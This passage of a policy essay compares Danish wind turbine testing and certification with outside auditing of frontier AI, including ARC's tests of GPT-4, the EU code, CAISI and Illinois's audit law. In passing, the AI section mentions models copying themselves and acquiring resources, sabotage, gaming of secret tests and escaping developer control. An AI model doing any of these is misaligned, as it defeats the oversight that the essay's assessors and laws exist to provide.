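Load calculations show whether a turbine is strong enough. Buyers also want to know how much electricity it will produce, which the IEC covers in a separate standard, IEC 61400-12-1. The first version appeared in 1998. Its replacement, Part 12-1 of IEC's *Wind turbines* (2005), set out the modern procedure, and the IEC revised it in 2017 and 2022.

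The tester puts up a mast two to four rotor diameters from the turbine, with a cup anemometer at hub height. Instruments record the wind speed, electrical power, temperature and air pressure. The tester discards periods when the turbine was out of order, or when the mast or the turbine was in the wake of another object, and averages the rest over ten-minute periods. Averaging is needed because a gust that reaches the mast may miss the rotor or reach it some seconds later.

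The next step is to correct for air density. Cold air is denser and carries more energy. At normal sea-level pressure, air at −10 °C has a density of about 1.34 kilograms per cubic metre, and at 30 °C about 1.16, a difference of 15 per cent. For a stall-regulated turbine the correction is

P_n = P × (1.225 / ρ)

where 1.225 is the density of standard air at sea level. For a turbine that limits its power by pitching its blades, the tester corrects the wind speed instead, by the cube root of the density ratio. Otherwise a turbine tested in a Danish winter would look better than the same model tested in a Spanish summer.

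The tester then sorts the ten-minute averages into wind-speed bins half a metre per second wide and takes the average power in each. The bin for 10 metres per second runs from 9.75 to 10.25. A complete test needs at least half an hour of data in every bin and 180 hours altogether. The team at Gedser had collected less than a third of that total.

Take a rotor 10 metres across, the size that Økær's 5-metre blades made. Its area is 78.5 square metres, and at 10 metres per second the power in the wind is

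½ × 1.225 × 78.5 × 10³ ≈ 48,100 watts

Under Betz's limit, the turbine can capture at most 28.5 kilowatts of the power in the wind. If it delivers 17 kilowatts, it captures 35 per cent of the wind's power.

Now suppose that the anemometer reads 3 per cent low, 9.7 metres per second when the wind is really blowing at 10. The tester then calculates only 43.9 kilowatts in the wind, and the same 17 kilowatts appears to be 39 per cent of it. A small error in speed becomes about three times as large in power because

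(1 + e)³ ≈ 1 + 3e

when e is small. At 3 per cent the exact figure is 1.03³ = 1.093, an error of just over 9 per cent. Above the wind speed at which the turbine reaches full power, the curve is flat and the error hardly matters, so the effect on a year's energy is smaller.

The standard requires an uncertainty for every bin, which combines a statistical part that shrinks as the tester collects more data and an instrument part that does not. If 12 averages in our bin scatter by about 1 kilowatt, the statistical uncertainty is 1/√12, or 0.29 kilowatts. An anemometer uncertain by 3 per cent adds about 1.53 kilowatts. Because the two are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.56 kilowatts. A better anemometer would reduce this total, but another year of data would barely change it.

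Finally, the tester calculates the annual energy production for a range of yearly average winds. This is the wind atlas calculation done in steps. The tester multiplies the power in each bin by the hours per year that the wind spends there, then adds up the results. With a yearly average of 7 metres per second and the spread of wind speeds that the standard assumes, the wind is in our bin for about 283 hours a year, so the bin contributes about 4,800 kilowatt-hours. The calculation assumes that the turbine never breaks down, so a buyer still needs to know how reliable the make is, as Danish owners did when they read the fault reports in their magazine.

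### Measuring loads and testing blades

The simulations are only as accurate as the model, so engineers compare them with measurements from a real turbine. IEC 61400-13 covers the measurement of mechanical loads, and the Danish Energy Agency dates its current edition to December 2015. Technicians glue strain gauges, which change their electrical resistance when stretched, to the blade roots, the main shaft and the tower. A gauge measures stretching rather than force, so they calibrate it with a known load, such as the blade's own weight. If a 100-kilogram blade has its centre of gravity 2 metres from the root, its weight puts a bending moment of about 1,960 newton-metres on the root when the blade is horizontal. The technicians then collect ten-minute records across a range of wind speeds and turbulence levels, along with starts, stops and emergency stops. If the measured loads differ from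 the calculated ones, the model needs correcting.

IEC 61400-23, which covers full-scale tests of blades, first appeared as a technical specification in 2001 and became a full standard in 2014. In a static test, the laboratory bolts the blade's root to a heavy stand and pulls the blade with winches until it bears the design load plus a margin. Grove-Nielsen did a less exact version of this test with sandbags. He had no means of doing the fatigue test, in which the laboratory shakes the blade back and forth millions of times.

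A laboratory cannot spend 20 years testing a blade, so it raises the load to shorten the test. Under the tenth-power rule for glass fibre, 2 million cycles at a load 48 per cent higher do about as much damage as 100 million ordinary cycles. At one cycle a second, this cuts the test from over three years to 23 days. But the result depends on the exponent. If the true exponent is 9, the shorter test does only about two-thirds of the intended damage, and the laboratory might pass a blade that would fail in service.

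Risø had its own blade testing centre at Sparkær in Jutland. By the end of 2000 the centre was accredited for static and fatigue tests and could take blades of up to 42 metres, according to the department's report for 1999 and 2000. In the same report, *Wind atlas analysis and application program (WAsP)* (Mortensen, Landberg and colleagues, 2001) describes the department's wind atlas software.

### What made agreement possible

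The delegates to TC 88 could draw on established physics. Betz's theory was almost 70 years old by their first meeting, and structural engineers had long known that wind pressure rises with the square of speed. Some of the rules are approximate. Miner's rule, for example, ignores the order in which large and small load cycles arrive, and Sørensen and Toft give it an uncertainty of 30 per cent. But engineers can quantify this uncertainty and allow for it in the safety factor.

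Engineers could also measure the wind a turbine would face. An anemometer gives the same kind of reading at any site, and the wind does not depend on the make of turbine. IEA Wind's *Database on Wind Characteristics* collected field measurements to help researchers improve the load cases. AI testers have no comparable description of the situations in which a general-purpose model will be used.

Having a definition of failure helped. In the drafts that Beurskens reviewed, a limit state is the point at which the load on a part equals its strength, and beyond the failure limit state the part breaks. People can agree on whether a tower has fallen down but still disagree about how many falling towers are acceptable. Sørensen and Toft could settle on a figure partly because they counted only economic losses.

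Lastly, researchers could test their models against instrumented machines. The strongest check is to record a prediction before the measurement. Risø's researchers did this for a 10-metre turbine that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory ran in a large NASA wind tunnel, and reported excellent agreement. They were judging their own model, but the result is more convincing than a fit made afterwards because they made the prediction first.

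Comparisons also exposed gaps in the load models. In the 1990s some stall-regulated turbines developed violent edgewise vibrations in their blades, which the models could not reliably predict because nobody knew the damping well enough. The researchers worked with the manufacturer Bonus on a device in the nacelle that made the blades of a running turbine vibrate, and measured how quickly the vibration died away. This gave them a damping value for the model. Turbines had thus been in commercial service for years with a failure mode that approval based on the earlier calculations could not have caught.

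### Hills, tall rotors and other disputes

Most of the methods were first developed for flat ground. Erik Lundtang Petersen, who thought of the wind atlas method, says that it gives good results in terrain that "isn't too complicated" (DTU Wind Energy). On a ridge, wind speeds at the mast and the turbine can differ by several per cent, and because power depends on the cube of wind speed, this causes a large error in power. The 2005 power curve standard corrects for this with site calibration. Before the turbine goes up, the tester puts one mast where it will stand and another at the measuring position, and works out the ratio between the two wind speeds for each wind direction. This can't be done once the turbine is standing, because it occupies the first mast's position.

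An owner in this situation can use an anemometer on the nacelle, following a separate IEC method, Part 12-2 of *Wind turbines* (2013). The rotor disturbs the air that reaches the anemometer, so the tester needs a correction from another turbine of the same type. Because that correction may not hold in different terrain, the method sorts sites into terrain classes.

Wind on a hillside also has an upward component, and two makes of cup anemometer that agree in a wind tunnel may respond to it differently. The IEC warned in 2005 that the choice of anemometer could influence the result even after proper calibration. For loads, the 2005 edition of the design standard was the first with detailed requirements for assessing complex terrain, earthquakes and the wakes of neighbouring turbines, according to the foreword to Part 1 of IEC's *Wind turbines* (2005).

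Larger rotors made it less adequate to measure wind speed only at the hub, even on flat land. Peter Hjuler Jensen compares that older practice to measuring the wind on the small white spot in the middle of a football pitch when the rotor sweeps the whole pitch. If a rotor 100 metres across has its hub at 100 metres and the wind increases with height at a typical rate, a wind of 10 metres per second at the hub is about 8.7 at the rotor's lowest point and 10.8 at its highest. The power in each square metre of wind is nearly twice as great at the top. Two sites with the same wind speed at the hub can therefore supply a turbine with different amounts of energy. The IEC's 2017 edition changed the definition of wind speed and took account of how speed and direction vary with height, which testers can measure from a distance with lidar, a laser instrument.

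The standard's wording can also cause disagreement. The fourth edition lists a normal temperature range of −10 to +40 °C, and somebody asked whether a turbine had to reach full power at 40 °C. In February 2025, six years after publication, the committee issued an official interpretation that the turbine must be able to generate at that temperature, but not necessarily at full power.

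## 1995 to today: commercial bodies take over certification

Commercial bodies had already been certifying turbines for years when they replaced Risø, which stopped issuing its own approvals for turbines in Denmark in 1995. DNV, a Norwegian classification society, dates its experience in the field to the 1980s on its customer page *Wind turbine type certification*. It still maintains certificates issued under the old guidelines of Germanischer Lloyd (GL), a German classification society with which it later merged.

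The handover in Denmark was gradual. Larsen and Skrumsager's *Annual Progress Report for 2000* still had a separate section on type approval. In the survey *Experience of Wind Turbine Manufacturers with Wind Turbine Certification* (Van Hulle, Nath and colleagues, 2000), the Danish manufacturer Bonus said that Sweden, Britain, Greece, India and Spain all accepted Danish approvals "from either DNV or Risø".

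On 1 January 2005 a new Danish order, *Bekendtgørelse om teknisk godkendelsesordning for konstruktion, fremstilling og opstilling af vindmøller*, replaced the order of May 1991. From then on a certifying company had to approve each turbine type and each project. The Energy Agency placed a secretariat at Risø, which maintained the rules, coordinated Danish work on standards and published lists of valid approvals. A committee of manufacturers, owners, insurers, grid companies and certifiers advised the agency. The secretariat worked under one-year agreements, according to Lemming's *Årsrapport for Energistyrelsens Godkendelsessekretariat for Vindmøller 2009* (2010).

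This arrangement let the state keep some influence over certification at little cost. The secretariat spent 2.87 million kroner in 2010, when wind companies in Denmark had a turnover of about 55 billion kroner (Lemming and Friis, 2011, *Årsrapport for Energistyrelsens Godkendelsessekretariatet for vindmøller 2010*). Turbine makers and owners paid for the examinations.

Commercial bodies did not take over approvals of small turbines, which had to be cheap. Lemming and Friis write that companies such as DNV and GL had no economic reason to do them. Risø, by then part of DTU, therefore went back to approving turbines, now those with rotors of up to 200 square metres. The Energy Agency also authorised Strange Skriver, the owners' association's technical consultant, to approve turbines with rotors of up to 40 square metres. By the end of 2010, Risø and Skriver had together dealt with 51 small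 turbines, of which 16 had been approved or registered and 23 were test machines. Skriver's firm still certifies home-built turbines.

In 2016 the Energy Agency took over the scheme from DTU Wind Energy, which ended the laboratory's responsibility for it after 37 years.

### Who examines the examiners

A company that certifies turbines in Denmark must hold either a licence from the Danish Energy Agency or accreditation. The agency can license companies to certify small turbines, onshore projects and modified or moved turbines, but only accredited companies can issue type certificates for large turbines. Accreditation comes from DANAK, the Danish accreditation body, or from a foreign counterpart that has signed the European agreement on mutual recognition, so a certifier accredited in Germany doesn't have to be examined again in Denmark.

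The Danish Energy Agency's *Certifying bodies that issue certificates on wind turbines or projects* lists the current certifiers and the national bodies that accredit them. In Denmark, DANAK accredits DNV's Danish company. In Germany, DAkkS accredits TÜV NORD, TÜV SÜD and DEWI-OCC, which is now part of the UL group. COFRAC in France accredits Bureau Veritas, and UKAS in Britain accredits Lloyd's Register, which certifies projects only.

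The Danish authorities have relied heavily on this system. In 2010 the secretariat made no spot checks of certifiers' approvals and left follow-up with makers mainly to the certifiers, whose accreditation required it. It did sit on expert committees that DNV and GL had set up to safeguard the quality of their certification. The state also knows less about each turbine than it used to. Certifiers once had to send the secretariat their evaluation report with each approval. They now have to send the Energy Agency only the certificate, though the agency can ask for more.

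### From IEC WT 01 to IECRE

An international design standard does not determine who checks a turbine or in what order. In 2000, turbine makers told Van Hulle and colleagues in a survey that the number of different certificates confused customers abroad. A full type certification took six months to two years, and certifying the same turbine for another country added about three months. The certifiers had sent the questionnaires to their own customers, and only about 55 per cent came back, so the real complaints may have been stronger.

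The IEC's answer was a common procedure, which has had three versions:

| Procedure | First published | Place in Danish law |
|---|---|---|
| IEC WT 01 | April 2001 | Basis of the 2005 order |
| IEC 61400-22 | May 2010 | Part of the 2013 order |
| IECRE OD-501 (types) and OD-502 (projects) | After 2015 | Basis of the 2020 and 2023 orders |

Common steps allowed a certifier in one country to accept a test or approval from another. Risø also contributed through Peter Hauge Madsen, the former head of its Test Station, who chaired the group responsible for IEC 61400-22 until June 2010.

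By 2015 the IEC was phasing out IEC 61400-22 as a standard and using it as the basis of a certification scheme under IECRE. *Årsrapport for Energistyrelsens Godkendelsessekretariat for vindmøller 2015* (Friis, Daub and Conti, 2016) reports that the Danish secretariat prompted a decision to freeze the old text until 2017, or until the consequences were clear. Most of the old text's content then carried over into OD-501 and OD-502, so manufacturers saw less change than the new names suggest.

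### The modules of a type certificate

The Vestas V112, a 3-megawatt turbine with a 112-metre rotor, received a Danish approval in December 2010. A certifier assesses a turbine like this in five compulsory modules.

The maker first writes a design basis, which states its assumptions, such as the standards it follows, the wind class, the load cases, the safety factors and the design life. The certifier checks that the list is complete before anyone spends months on calculations. WT 01 had no separate module for this step, but IEC 61400-22 and OD-501 begin with it.

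The V112's approval covered towers of 84 and 94 metres for class II winds, and one of 119 metres for class III. A simple calculation suggests why the tallest tower went with the calmer class. The push of a gust on the parked rotor rises with the square of the wind speed, and it bends the foot of the tower in proportion to the tower's height. The 50-year gust is 59.5 metres per second in class II and 52.5 in class III, so the ratio of the bending moments is

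(119 / 94) × (52.5 / 59.5)² ≈ 0.99

The taller tower in the milder wind has to bear almost the same moment. (This leaves out the wind on the tower itself and the loads while the turbine runs.)

**Design evaluation.** The certifier then examines the load calculations, the control and safety systems, and the strength of the blades, machinery and tower. Certifiers commonly run their own load simulations so that they do not depend on the maker's model. The 2005 Danish order added requirements that the wind and soil assumptions suit Denmark and that at least one brake be aerodynamic. Blade makers and owners had recognized the need for such a brake after the runaways of 1978.

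In type testing, engineers measure a real turbine's power curve and loads, test its safety functions and test a blade in the laboratory. Under the 2005 order, each new blade type needed a strength calculation, then a static and a dynamic test of a prototype, with loads in both directions along each of the blade's two main axes. The certifier could demand further tests if the documents were uncertain, a value looked odd or the maker had used an unusual calculation method.

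In the manufacturing evaluation, the certifier checks that the factory can build what the drawings describe, usually by relying on a certified quality management system and inspecting some production. Small makers told Van Hulle and colleagues that such systems were too expensive for them. The Spanish maker Ecotècnia raised a more serious problem, that in some Spanish cases nobody followed up the approvals and customers received turbines that differed somewhat from the certified ones.

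In the final evaluation, the certifier brings the results together, including whether the measured loads agree with the calculated ones, and writes a report that supports the certificate. The 2005 order also required installation and user manuals at this point. Makers can add optional modules, for example on foundations, noise or power quality.

The modules cover mostly the same things as Risø's old approvals. The largest difference is that a maker can now read the requirements in advance.

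A type certificate usually lasts up to five years, during which the maker may sell and erect the type. Turbines already standing may stay after the certificate expires. The certifier's work continues while the certificate is valid. Under the 2005 order, the holder of a full approval had to report to its certifier every year on anything that affected safety, output or quality.

### Prototypes, open questions and sites

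Makers must put up a turbine to finish the type tests, and they usually want to start selling before the last report is ready. Danish rules therefore allow temporary certificates. Most of the periods below come from the Danish Energy Agency's *Order on technical certification and servicing of wind turbines etc* (2023), but those for type and project certificates come from its *Guidance on Executive Order on technical certification and servicing of wind turbines*, which explains the 2020 order.

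| Certificate | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Specific turbines of a new type at one location | Up to 3 years, plus an extension of up to 1 year |
| Provisional type | A type with open questions that do not matter much for safety | 1 year at a time, 3 years in all |
| Type | Every unit of a design | Typically no more than 5 years for new sales |
| Project | Specific turbines and their foundations at a site | In practice, as long as the turbines stand |
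| Supplementary | A turbine that someone has modified or moved, or wants to keep after a test period | Varies |

The owner of a turbine must take it down when its prototype or provisional certificate expires, unless a certifier extends or replaces the certificate. The public limits on an unfinished design cover both how long and where it can operate.

The 2005 order divided approvals into classes A, B and C, a system that developed from the limited certificates Risø gave to unproven machines. Class A was the full approval, class B allowed minor questions to stay open for a year, and class C covered only the safety of test turbines. Bonus normally started with class B, which took two to three months of dialogue with DNV, and moved to class A once the measurements were ready. The V112's first approval was also class B. In the same month, Siemens received class C approvals for four turbines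 of a new 3-megawatt type.

Makers in other countries envied the Danish classes, and some asked for them in any common European system. A survey by Van Hulle and colleagues recommended prototype certification "as in Denmark", and the later international procedures include it. This is some of the better evidence that practices from the public laboratory passed into commercial certification, although DNV and GL staff co-wrote the survey and their companies would sell the extra certificates.

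A project certificate asks whether a turbine suits its site. Suppose that a turbine designed for class III, with a reference wind of 37.5 metres per second, is to stand on a ridge where the 50-year wind is 39. The pressure of the wind is then

(39 / 37.5)² ≈ 1.08

times what the designer assumed. The maker has to show that the affected parts have 8 per cent to spare or offer a stronger model. Low turbulence on the ridge would reduce fatigue but would not make the extreme wind any weaker. The certifier also examines the foundation and how the crew puts the turbine up.

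In 2005 the owner needed project approval before starting the turbines. Today the owner must get it no later than three months after the last turbine in the project begins to operate, so a wind farm may already be running when the certifier finishes its work.

### What Danish law now requires

The current rules are in Executive Order 648 of 30 May 2023, which took effect that July and covers safety, servicing and noise. For turbines with rotors above 200 square metres, a type certificate must meet requirements at least equivalent to the compulsory modules of OD-501, where these concern safety and health. An annex lists ten IEC standards relevant for this purpose, including those on design, gearboxes, blades, towers, load measurement and lightning.

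Under the "at least equivalent" rule, a maker may use other standards if they contain the same elements and achieve the same level of safety. The Danish Energy Agency's guidance calls this freedom of methodology. This freedom lets makers use better methods that the IEC has not yet adopted. The certifier makes the initial judgement of whether a method is equivalent. The 2005 order required certifiers to consult the secretariat about any deviation that raised a question of principle. The 2023 order has no such requirement, although the Energy Agency can still intervene.

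Danish certification law no longer covers power output. The 2005 order required a measured power curve, and its stated purpose covered energy and quality as well as safety, but none of the ten standards in the current annex is about power performance. The Danish Energy Agency explains that professional buyers have a financial interest in good investments and demand compliance with standards themselves. This seems reasonable for output, because a buyer can compare the metered output with the contract within a year or so. A weak bond inside a blade is much harder for a buyer to find, and a falling blade may hit someone who never signed the contract.

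Owners who build a single turbine for themselves, with a rotor of between 5 and 40 square metres, can use a simpler test that recalls the early 1980s. The tower has to withstand a pull at the height of the nacelle of at least

N = 300 pascals × A

where A is the rotor's area, and each blade separately has to withstand the same force. For a rotor of 40 square metres this is 12,000 newtons, about the weight of 1,200 kilograms. By the thrust formula in the 1979 manual, an ideal rotor would feel this push in a wind of about 23 metres per second. The owner must also test the protection against runaway in a wind of at least 8 metres per second. The turbine then has to run for at least three months and produce as much energy as 500 hours at full power would give. The limit of 40 square metres would exclude the turbines that the blacksmiths built with 5-metre blades in 1978, whose rotors swept nearly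 twice that area.

### The maker chooses the certifier and pays it

Under the 2023 order, the applicant pays for certification. A turbine maker can choose among several accredited companies, so each has a commercial reason to be quick, cheap and pleasant to deal with. The company that issues a certificate must also recall it if it finds serious faults, which means acting against its own customer.

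In 2000, turbine makers asked for lower certification costs, no expansion of the procedures, and more competition between certifiers. Some complained that they had left out technical improvements because certifying them was tedious, which is a drawback of strict certification. More competition might lower the price of an honest examination, but it might also reward the least thorough certifier.

The market was concentrated. Five companies could issue type approvals in Denmark in 2010, but DNV had issued every large-turbine approval on that year's list. Only two manufacturers, Vestas and Siemens, held current approvals for large turbines. DNV and GL merged in 2013 after the authorities approved the plan, as *The merger between DNV and GL is now approved* reported. A dominant certifier has less reason to fear losing a customer, but fewer rivals who might expose its mistakes.

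Several arrangements blur the line between maker and examiner further:

- The trade magazine PES carried a proposal for intense collaboration between designer and certifier from an early stage, to improve quality and reach the market sooner. This brings back something like Risø's mixture of advice and approval, without a public owner.
- DNV, Risø and the Danish technology institute FORCE jointly owned Blaest, the centre that tested blades commercially. DNV could therefore profit from tests whose results it later assessed.
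- The Energy Agency may license a maker to certify its own onshore projects, provided that they stay within the limits of the type certificate. Vestas holds such a licence. The law calls the result a project certificate, but by the definition of the three parties it is a first-party declaration.

A certificate can also become meaningless. Denmark had expected to use certificates from a British scheme for small turbines. But according to Lemming and Friis, by 2010 the scheme had been weakened until it offered only manufacturers' declarations, which Denmark could not accept directly.

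Certifiers also have reasons to be strict. About half of the companies in the 2000 survey said that insurers or lenders required certification, and nearly all cited customer requests. Insurers, lenders and customers lose money when a certified turbine breaks, so a reputation for leniency would soon make a certifier's certificates less valuable. Two-thirds of the makers also saw technical benefits. The German maker Husumer Schiffswerft disliked the cost but still thought that the independent check found more faults. None of this proves that certifiers resist pressure in a particular case. No public body routinely repeats their work, so a lenient decision might come to light only after an accident.

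### When certified turbines fail

Between 2001 and 2010 the Danish secretariat counted 35 serious accidents: 14 fallen blades, 16 fallen pieces of blades, 3 fires and 2 total losses. Most pieces landed close to the turbine, and nobody reported injuries to bystanders or damage to other people's property. Denmark had about 5,000 turbines at the end of that period, so the rate was roughly

35 / (10 × 5,000) = 0.0007

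or 7 accidents a year for every 10,000 turbines. The secretariat put the list together from information supplied by makers, insurers and the owners' association. It includes only one total loss in 2008, although two turbines collapsed within a week that year, so it may be incomplete or may classify accidents differently. Old machines that Risø had approved stood alongside newer, commercially certified ones, and the totals do not separate them. They therefore can't show whether the handover made turbines safer. They do show where the danger was, since 30 of the 35 accidents involved blades.

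The best-known recent failure was another blade failure, at Vineyard Wind, an offshore wind farm south of Massachusetts. On 13 July 2024 a 107-metre blade broke there, and debris washed up on Nantucket's beaches. The turbine was a 13-megawatt Haliade-X made by GE Vernova, and DNV had certified the type. GE Vernova attributed the break to insufficient bonding in the blade, a manufacturing fault that its own quality checks should have caught.

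If that explanation is right, the design that DNV had examined may have been sound, and the blade that broke was a bad copy of it. A type certificate protects against this only through the manufacturing evaluation, which samples the factory's work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one blade in 1,000 has a dangerous bond. An inspector who examines five blades has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. A wind farm with 62 turbines, the number planned at Vineyard Wind, needs 186 blades, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is

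1 − 0.999¹⁸⁶ ≈ 17%

The maker is mostly responsible for catching such a blade, by inspecting every blade it makes. The certifier can assess whether that inspection is good enough but cannot replace it.

DNV revised its blade standard, DNV-ST-0376, six weeks before the Vineyard Wind accident, through a joint project with 26 companies, including makers, operators and certifiers (DNV, 2024). The revision addresses faults that have occurred in large, flexible blades in service. Earlier standards had concentrated on safety, but this one also covers reliability and pays more attention to how manufacturing quality affects it. It also introduces damage tolerance, the principle that a blade with a flaw should survive until someone can find it. DNV's press release gives no figures on how many failures the new requirements would have prevented. The revision concerned the same kind of weakness as the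 accident, so the industry evidently knew about the problem while turbines with older certificates were still going up.

Under Denmark's 2023 order, a turbine owner must report a dangerous accident and its suspected cause to the Energy Agency without undue delay, and must have the turbine repaired and tested before restarting it. If the agency suspects a fault in the whole series, it informs the Danish Safety Technology Authority.

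Stricter standards take time to have an effect. The 2023 order lets certifiers renew or extend a certificate under the order that applied when they first issued it, and turbines already standing don't need a new type certificate. DNV still maintains certificates under IEC WT 01, which the IEC replaced in 2010.

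## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: outside assessors and the laws about them

A manufacturer that sells large turbines in Denmark has to pay an accredited company to examine them. In early 2023 no law required AI developers to let an outsider examine a model, and the first assessors worked by invitation. By December 2026 some assessors had staff inside the leading companies, government institutes were testing models before release, and three US states had passed laws about AI auditing. None of those laws allows anyone to block a release because of an assessor's findings.

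### Access by invitation

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and computing power without human help. It found the model ineffective at this, but it had tested early versions, not the one OpenAI released. Later that year, ARC's testing team became a separate nonprofit, METR, which is now probably the best-known outside assessor of frontier AI.

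In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test models. The United States put a similar body inside NIST, its standards institute, and in August 2024 that body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models. Developers took part voluntarily in both countries.

Companies also began to publish safety frameworks, policies that name the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve had done so by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can check a company against its framework. The paper distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to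 control the risks. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised compliance reviews.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what outside assessors could do by December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying user. Developers often left the evaluators' methods, and sometimes their names, out of the reports they published with new models. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts and examined a model once, and companies did not invite them back when they updated their systems. Developers also had a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any work that used confidential information.

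A few examinations were deeper. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work on a model whose weights it planned to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way of meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, much as Danish turbine makers may use methods other than the IEC's. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

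A developer that signs the code's safety chapter assesses each model against risk levels it set in its own framework. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work.

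Brundage and colleagues found that the code covers more kinds of harm than the safety laws of California and New York. It fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, while the two state laws cover misuse and unintended behaviour only in part. The code also partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the state laws leave out.

Developers report to the Commission on a model around the time they release it, but they do not wait for permission, so this is not certification. After release, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. In June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan,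 2026). The panel can warn the Commission about particular models.

### US agencies and the White House

The institute inside NIST is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

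The evaluators assess capabilities and risks relevant to national security. Developers may give them a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with an attack, the refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around it. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some tests run in classified environments. The agreements provide for sharing findings so that developers can voluntarily improve their products, but do not let CAISI block a release.

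In June President Trump signed executive order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its main procedure. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark that covers only advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model first goes to "trusted partners", critical infrastructure firms that get it early. Participation is voluntary, so the order delays a release only if the developer agrees.

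The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the article, Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors, and proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy also prevents buyers from learning which tests a model has passed or failed.

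The White House accord of 29 September covers more than cyber capabilities. It commits its signatories to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. According to Desai, the developer decides whether a finding calls for holding back a release.

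The accord is consistent with what the administration had said it wanted. The White House favoured having the industry police itself, and one official said of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had laws on transparency and reporting.

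The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) places its main duties on companies that train "frontier models" and have annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If he counts operations as the act does, those models fall outside its definition, even if the act covers Anthropic.

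The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

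From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a compliance review. Because the act lets each developer set its own capability thresholds, an auditor who thinks they are dangerously high has no clear ground for failing the developer.

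The act's rules on auditors are fairly detailed:

- An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
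- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what it removed and why.

The restrictions on access address a reasonable worry about security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review at Amazon Web Services later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. But a developer could also use the restrictions to make an audit slow and shallow, and the act does not provide for an outside referee to settle disagreements about what is reasonably necessary.

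The act does not make release depend on the audit. The developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the part third parties played in them, but it does not need anyone's approval to deploy. Auditors report once a year, so a company could release several models between audits. From January 2027, the only document a large developer must file before deploying a frontier model in Illinois is a disclosure statement with details such as its addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing it is 1,000 dollars a day.

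The penalties for more serious violations are also small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company the act covers, and up to 3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to companies that skip their audit or break their own framework. If a framework promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can punish the company for releasing one, but only with a fine.

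### Virginia and California decide who may audit

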